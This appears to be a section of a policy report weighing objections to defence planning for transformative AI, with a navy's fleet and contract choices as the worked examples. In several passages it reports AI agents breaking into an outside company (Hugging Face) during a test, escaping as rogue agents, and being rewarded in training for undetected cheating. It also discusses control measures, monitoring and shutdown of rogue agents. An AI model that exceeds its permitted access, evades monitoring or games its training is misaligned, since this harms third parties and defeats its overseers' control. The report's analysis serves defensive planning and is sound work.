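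The Navy has little freedom to delay the first Columbia-class submarines. The Ohio class will start retiring in 2027 or 2028, at one boat a year, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy to receive first Columbia-class nuclear submarine in 2028*, and the Congressional Research Service estimated that the first Columbia would be 17 months late. But the Navy plans to have bought only seven of the 12 boats by fiscal 2030, so it can spend several years trying to detect its own submarines and still change its mind about the other five.

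### Where the methods fail

Every method here depends on somebody listing the right futures. Dewar and colleagues admit that planners often shorten a long list by dropping the failures that seem least likely, and that the disappearance of the Soviet threat could easily have been dropped this way before it happened. They recommend including people from outside the organisation, who are less attached to its plans. That should help, but outsiders read the same news and may share the planners' blind spots.

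Leaving out a possible future can change the answer to the fleet problem. Suppose an opponent's AI breaks into the uncrewed vessels and, through their data links, into the crewed ships. Keeping the order might then score 70, moving a fifth 20 and delay 50. The greatest regret from moving a fifth becomes 50, the same as from keeping the order, so delay becomes the safest choice, with a greatest regret of 40. More careful arithmetic wouldn't have revealed this, because the navy's original table didn't include that future.

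Organisations also ignore signposts that they chose themselves. The US Navy planned its littoral combat ship as a small vessel that could change jobs by swapping equipment. In 2013 Congress's auditors warned that the Navy was buying ships before tests had shown that the equipment worked, but the Navy kept buying them. It gave up on the submarine-hunting equipment in 2022, and in 2023 it retired one of the ships, the USS *Sioux City*, after less than five years in service. By the time a test fails, shipyards have hired workers, members of Congress have promised jobs, and officers have built careers on the programme. To act on a signpost about AI, planners would have to overcome the same pressures with evidence that is easier to dispute than a failed equipment test.

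This weakens the case for adaptive plans in particular. Suppose the navy in the example could order its ships in two batches and decide on the second after three years, when it knew more about AI. Smaller batches cost more per ship, so this plan might score 85 with slow AI, 70 with medium and 60 with fast. Its greatest regret is 10, half that of moving a fifth. But if AI is fast and the navy buys the second batch anyway, the plan might score 30. With fast AI, ordering in batches is then better than moving a fifth only if the navy is more than two-thirds likely to act on its signpost.

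Contracts can improve the chance that officials act on the signpost. If the contract lapses unless the navy and the legislature approve the second batch by a fixed date, the programme's supporters have to show that its assumptions about AI still hold. When the second batch goes ahead by default, an official who wants to act on the signpost has to cancel it and face a dispute with the shipyard.

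## Objections to planning for AI as a doomsday event

A navy that orders ships in batches because of AI has decided that transformative AI is worth planning for. Many critics disagree with that decision, or object to the kind of plan that usually results. Two of the six objections below apply to almost any plan for responding to an AI disaster. The other four are narrower, so someone who accepted them could still plan differently.

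| Objection | What it opposes |
| --- | --- |
| The event is undefined, and AI will spread slowly | Planning for one sudden event |
| The harm may build up without setting off an alarm | Planning only for a sudden event |
| Plans for unmanageable disasters mainly reassure | Any response plan that nobody could carry out |
| A response would come too late | Response planning in general |
| Military planning brings secrecy and exaggeration | Putting the armed forces in charge |
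| Talk of doom delays useful AI | Describing AI as a doomsday risk |

### Whether AI will spread like electricity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against expecting an AGI event in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed societies enormously but over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them, and both from the slow process by which organisations change their work to use those products. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the laboratory wouldn't transform the economy equally suddenly.

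Electric power took nearly 40 years from Edison's first generating station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

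On this view, AGI will never have an arrival date. If the term means AI that can do all economically valuable work, people will move to tasks that AI can't yet do, and those tasks will become the valuable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes comparable to the accident records that car insurers use. If they are right, the Ottawa organisers had no basis for arguing from a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence.

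The rapid progress of 2026 doesn't by itself refute this claim, which is about how fast people put AI to use. GenAI.mil's 1.5 million daily users look like a better counterexample, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn against counting users without asking how much they use a product. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. If each of the Pentagon's daily users saved ten minutes in an eight-hour day, they would save about 2% of their working time.

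The attack on Hugging Face does more damage to their case. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that an AI system would have to behave well in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. But Hugging Face hadn't trusted OpenAI's agents with anything when they broke in during a test, so slow adoption offered no protection. Two months before the attack, Kapoor and Narayanan had acknowledged in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

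They went further in September 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers during model development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. However, they think the incidents support their expectation of continuity, because the public learned about rogue agents while the agents were still bad at hiding and far from causing serious harm. That is true so far, but a few incidents can't show that more capable agents will also be clumsy.

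In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In a partial test of this prediction, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that giving to charity is a weak test, since people often do it willingly. Their prediction therefore still stands as worded, but that would do little to reassure a security officer who worries about AI talking a sailor into revealing a password.

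Their essay also excludes military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs separate analysis, so a defence ministry can't cite the essay as a reason to do nothing. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

The objection is right about the economy and about AGI as an event with a date, and a navy shouldn't write a plan that begins on the day AGI arrives. But it fails for escaped agents and cyberattacks, which can do harm before anyone has adopted the AI system that causes it. These are also the events that officials can define and observe. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to choose measures that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if key assumptions prove wrong. A planner using robust decision making would look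 for much the same measures.

### Harm that never sets off an alarm

AI could also weaken people's control over their own societies without any attack, even if every AI system did as it was told. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people fairly well largely because they depend on them. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI replaced people in these roles, the state would have less reason to care what people wanted. The paper compares this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less.

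In this argument, armed forces are a cause of the problem. A government today can't badly mistreat the population from which it recruits, and the people it recruits can refuse orders. Automation weakens both limits. If an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 300 people aboard a destroyer, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is about 95%. If ten people ashore could carry out the same order with uncrewed vessels, the chance would be less than 10%. These figures are only an illustration, because real sailors influence one another, but a navy that buys uncrewed vessels to save on crews also removes people who could refuse unlawful orders.

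Rivalry between states makes the process hard to stop, because a country that keeps people in these roles may fall behind one that doesn't. Attempts to correct one part of society may also fail because of changes in another. For example, voters might ask the government to protect jobs, but companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use their money to influence the government.

A review trigger based on yearly change could miss a gradual decline in human decision-making. Suppose a navy orders a review whenever the share of decisions made by people falls by more than 5% in a year. If the share falls by 4% every year, the navy never holds a review, and after 20 years the share is only 44% of what it was. A trigger that compared each year's share with the 2026 level would work better. If the navy set it at a total fall of one fifth, the review would come in the sixth year.

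Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the decline would be so smooth. He points out that every feedback makes matters worse in the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues, and in similar work by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The scenarios leave out the strikes, political movements and conflicts that new technologies have often provoked. People would also react to what they expected AI to do. Just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank, the expectation that very powerful AI was approaching might cause a sudden social break, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the technology existed.

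Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this reply. They expect that governments with advanced AI could predict protests and stop them early. Both accounts could be right at different times, since workers and soldiers can resist most effectively while a state still needs them. Jedlička's argument is therefore stronger for the next few years than for a later period when AI does most of the work.

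Gradual and sudden harm can also combine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken a society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. In a navy, crews might slowly forget how to navigate and repair engines without AI, and no single year's loss would seem serious. Then a faulty update could disable the software across the fleet in one day.

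This objection defeats a plan triggered only by dramatic events, but planners can meet it by measuring slow changes as well. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point in a guide to their views on their website, AI as Normal Technology, where they regretted not making clear that resilience also matters against diffuse harms. A defence ministry can do little about the tax system or the job market, but it can decide how many people must agree before its weapons fire.

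### Plans that mainly reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that covered disasters nobody knew how to manage. Organisations wrote these plans with little relevant experience and little chance to test them, and used them to persuade the public, regulators and often themselves that they were in control. The planners treated the unmanageable disaster as a larger version of a problem they understood, and Clarke didn't think they were usually lying.

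Nuclear civil defence was one of his main cases. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American officials planned to move well over 100 million people out of likely target areas during a crisis with the Soviet Union. They hoped that, with several days' warning, about four fifths of the population could survive. Much of their confidence came from evacuations before hurricanes and floods. But a hurricane leaves most of the country intact to help the victims and, unlike an attacker, can't change targets when people move.

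The oil industry made the same kind of mistake in Alaska. Alyeska, the consortium that ran the pipeline terminal at Valdez, had a plan for a very large spill but experience only of small ones. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, the barge meant to carry the response equipment was out of service. It reached the ship after about 14 hours, although the plan had set a response time of about five. Even if crews had arrived on time, they could probably have recovered only a small part of the roughly 11 million gallons of oil spilled. The plan had its effect before the accident, by helping to convince regulators that tankers could safely use Prince William Sound.

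Some AI plans sought by worried officials would fit this description. The clearest example is a worldwide shutdown of infected machines, because players in RAND's exercises asked for one but doubted it could be done. Suppose ten specialists need six hours to isolate one data centre in a drill. Isolating 200 in the same time would take 2,000 specialists, working while the agents interfered with their communications. A ministry that cited the drill as evidence that the larger plan would work would be repeating Alyeska's error.

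A plan can pass the five tests set out at the start of this report and still not work. The nuclear evacuation plan had an agency in charge, an event that would start it, legal authority, and some money and staff. Officials also held exercises, though they never emptied a large city. Passing the tests shows that people have prepared to act, but it does not show that their actions would work. A rehearsal can test that only if it is allowed to fail.

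Clarke's critics can point to what happened after 1989. Tugs began to escort loaded tankers through Prince William Sound, local fishing crews trained with real equipment, and Congress required oil tankers to have double hulls. The new response arrangements are much more credible, so people can turn a fantasy document into a real plan. But the escorts and double hulls, which prevent spills, probably matter more than better ways of collecting oil. Fantasy planning also continued elsewhere. BP's response plan for the Gulf of Mexico, in force when its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, listed walruses among the animals to protect, although none live there.

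Refusing to plan can also be useful when no plan would work. Clarke also studied the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, where Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that nobody could safely evacuate the surrounding area and refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The power company wrote a plan without the county, but the finished station never went into commercial operation. Local officials had more influence by saying that no workable plan existed than they would have had by helping to write a bad one.

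A navy could similarly state in its plan how many systems it can isolate in a day, how long its ships can operate alone, and at what point it has no effective response left. Vermeer did this for the United States in a study of last-resort measures, concluding that none of the three options was reliable. Ministries will be tempted to classify or soften such a statement because it admits weakness. Yet legislators need it more than any other part of the plan when they decide how much risk to let AI companies take.

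Clarke's objection is very strong against plans to defeat a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, but weak against a plan to disconnect a naval base and keep fuelling ships by hand, because the base can test that plan next month and publish the result.

### Whether the effort belongs in prevention

If a response to a disaster would fail, preventing the disaster seems better. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this argument furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that artificial superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. For anyone who believes this, planning for the aftermath is pointless, and the only useful work is stopping superintelligence from being built.

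This view has spread beyond researchers. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of AI that improved itself without limits. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded that Congress must pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

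The case for preventing AI attacks doesn't depend on a risk of extinction. The Hugging Face attack seems to have been easy to prevent. According to the Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards it uses in its commercial products. OpenAI also gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured test environment, and training had rewarded cheating that nobody detected. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that known methods of AI control, meaning restrictions on a model and monitoring of it, would have stopped the attack. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how companies organise safety work.

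Almost all of this lies outside a defence ministry's responsibilities. Developers decide how to test their models, and legislatures and civilian regulators decide what to require of developers. The third and fourth objections support each other here, because a general with a good plan for containing agents may weaken the case for prevention if politicians conclude that the problem is under control.

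There is still good reason to prepare a response. If AI policy mostly follows crises, as Smith and colleagues expect, some prevention will arrive only after the first disaster. Prevention can also fail. Suppose the chance of a serious incident is 10% a year without prevention and 5% with it. Over ten years, prevention would reduce the chance of at least one incident from 65% to 40%. That would be a very good result, but a country would still be unwise not to prepare a response.

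The real disagreement is over whether people could survive the incident and do something useful about it, because the response is worth having only if they could. Participants in the Robot Insurgency doubted that anyone could counter agents that had spread so widely, but thought that resilience built beforehand could help the country survive. The incidents of 2026 were all small enough for the victims to recover. A plan for incidents of roughly that size, or ten times worse, has value even if nothing would help against a superintelligence.

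Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. Preventive restrictions on the leading companies would therefore delay wide access to a dangerous capability by months, unless governments also restricted models that anyone can download. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should use those months to strengthen defences.

On balance, the objection is right about where most of the effort should go, but a navy should still contribute to prevention, which it can do without a plan for doomsday. As a customer, the Pentagon could refuse to buy from a company that tests its most capable agents with the safeguards off and a connection to the outside world. It could also help protect AI companies' most advanced models from foreign spies.

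### What changes when the military takes charge

Problems handed to the armed forces tend to become secret, which worsens the dangers Clarke described. Outsiders eventually saw Alyeska's plan fail, but nobody outside government can check a classified plan for a rogue AI, and the officials who can see it may be the ones who wrote it.

Secrecy also makes it easier to exaggerate a threat. In the late 1950s some American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles and a large lead over the United States. Satellite photographs in 1961 helped show that it had only a handful, but the supposed "missile gap" had already helped justify a large American build-up. Satellite photographs can't show what a Chinese AI model can do, so a mistaken belief in an "AGI gap" could last longer.

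*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), published in a military journal, is an extreme example of the doomsday view. Zweibelson directs the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command but writes in a personal capacity. He calls for a "techno-eschatological" philosophy of war, which treats AI as a possible end of the world, and describes AGI as a weapon beyond even nuclear precedent. In his opening story, the US government seizes OpenAI under emergency powers in 2027. Three years later, an American AGI takes control of the country's defences, a Chinese AGI responds within 12 hours, and the two destroy so much modern technology that humanity returns to seventeenth-century conditions.

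Zweibelson wants the "Free World" to win the AGI race, although his story is a warning and he says existential risks would remain for whoever won. He also thinks a state without AGI couldn't stop one that used it for evil. A planner who believed this would see little point in anything except racing, which would deepen the security dilemma with China. Zweibelson calls people who expect AI to remain a controllable tool "boomers" and says they are in denial. Officers who doubt a forecast need to be able to say so without being labelled this way.

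Critics also worry about emergency powers. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses normal government procedure. A military seizure of an AI company before any attack would meet all three criteria. Kapoor and Narayanan compare the case for such measures with earlier attempts to restrict encryption software, which the US government eventually abandoned. Encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping.

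The military also has its own failures to deal with. The Breakthrough Journal argues that the focus on extinction has distracted from the more obvious danger of how people use and misuse AI, and notes that armed forces are already building AI weapons designed to kill. A chatbot and some hurried officers were enough to produce the false report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. An office that assigns its best people to superintelligence may have nobody left to check how analysts use software today.

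The article goes too far when it plays down the incidents because they happened in tests meant to push models to their limits. It compares the tests to test flights, which show engineers where an aircraft will fail. But Hugging Face was an outside company, and a test aircraft crashing into another company's factory would still be a serious accident.

The best reply to the objection is that emergencies expand military power most when nobody has planned for them. A plan written in peacetime can require civilian control, time limits and court review for any order to shut down a private data centre. Officials improvising during an attack are unlikely to add such limits. The armed forces also have to plan for their own networks and weapons, because nobody else has the access or authority to do so.

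The objection applies to putting the military in charge of the whole problem, but not to a navy's plan for its own systems, provided that legislators can read the plan and the same office also has to count ordinary failures.

### The charge that doom talk slows useful AI

Critics on the other side think defence ministries already worry too much. The US Navy's leadership holds that moving slowly is the greater danger. Fear can also slow a technology long after the reason for the fear has gone. Nuclear power is the best precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor note that nuclear accidents provoked a backlash in many countries, which is widely thought to have severely limited the technology's use. A similar reaction to a military AI accident could delay systems that detect mines or protect ships from missiles.

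Delay could also leave defenders weaker. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* warns that the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that essay's view of AI but share this concern. Companies have long used automated tools to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, and Google has added language models to such tools. If a government trained models to refuse this work, defenders would lose a useful tool, while a determined attacker could train another model without the restriction.

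There is little sign that talk of doom has slowed the Pentagon, which added ChatGPT to its platform even after the attack on Hugging Face. The effect may be greater under more cautious governments, but the critics need better evidence than people's worries.

Safety rules can also speed adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor call the trade-off between regulation and the spread of AI a false one. When American regulators set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence, fell behind and had to close. Both examples favour the argument, and a bad rule can still stop a useful product. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes the same case for countries, treating resilience and risk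 management as central to a competitive AI strategy.

The objection is a good argument against general bans and against using the word "doomsday" when a narrower description would do. Telling captains that AI might end civilisation doesn't help them decide whether to trust a radar assistant. But it is a poor reason not to practise without AI, since one day of practice a quarter takes only about 1.6% of working days, and a crew that can manage without a system has less reason to fear installing it.

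### Which objections conflict

Critics of AI planning often use several of these arguments together, but the first, that AI will spread slowly, and the fourth, that any response would come too late, can't both be right about the same future. If AI spreads slowly and rogue agents reveal themselves while they are still weak, governments will have time to respond. Every response would come too late only if AI moved faster than institutions could adapt, in which case it isn't a normal technology. A ministry that uses both arguments to justify not planning decided against planning before it considered them.

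Both views can be right about different dangers. AI might take decades to change how shipyards work but only a weekend to break into a port's computer systems. Planners should therefore ask whether each danger depends on people adopting AI. If it does, they probably have time to watch and adjust, but otherwise they have to prepare in advance.

People who fear superintelligence want few organisations to have the most capable models, so that governments can monitor those organisations, while Narayanan and Kapoor want many to have them. Concentrated power is one of the dangers they fear most, and a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone. They admit that spreading powerful models could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if their view is wrong, but say that restricting the models would make ordinary dangers worse if it is right. They don't think a compromise is likely to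 work.

The first and second objections share the premise that change will be gradual but differ on whether people will adapt. Calls for prevention conflict with calls for faster adoption, at least where prevention means a pause. Faster adoption also conflicts with the complaint that the military neglects present failures, because every new system adds to the failures that somebody has to find.

### No-regret actions that survive

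A no-regret action has to be worth its cost whichever critic is right. Narayanan and Kapoor list several, including early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They put open releases of powerful models in a separate group, because those would help if AI is normal but might make a superintelligence harder to control. For a navy, the following actions seem to pass, though some pass only in a modest form:

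| Action | Hardest objection for it | Form that survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practise working without AI | It delays adoption | One day a quarter, with crews still free to use AI on other days |
| Protect networks and keep backup communications | The plan may only reassure | Drills that can fail, with the results sent to legislators |
| Record AI failures and near misses | Military secrecy | A classified record with a public yearly count |
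| Decide who can switch off the navy's own AI | Response comes too late | Authority for local commanders, who needn't wait for headquarters |
| Track how many decisions people still make | The future is too uncertain | A comparison with a fixed year, which needs no forecast |
| Put safety conditions in contracts with AI developers | It delays adoption | Isolation and monitoring during tests, using methods that already exist |

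None of these measures would save a navy from the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. They meet the fourth objection only because they take little money or attention from prevention, and the last one contributes to prevention. All would be useful after an ordinary cyberattack or a faulty software update, so a navy wouldn't have wasted its money if AI progress stopped.

Several popular proposals fail. A worldwide shutdown plan fails, on Clarke's evidence, unless someone can show that it works at more than a few sites. A standing military power to enter private data centres fails because a government could use it to control AI companies. A general halt to military AI would deprive defenders of tools they already need. A navy might still decide that one of these is a necessary risk, but it would then have to say which forecast it was relying on and what would happen if that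 forecast was wrong.
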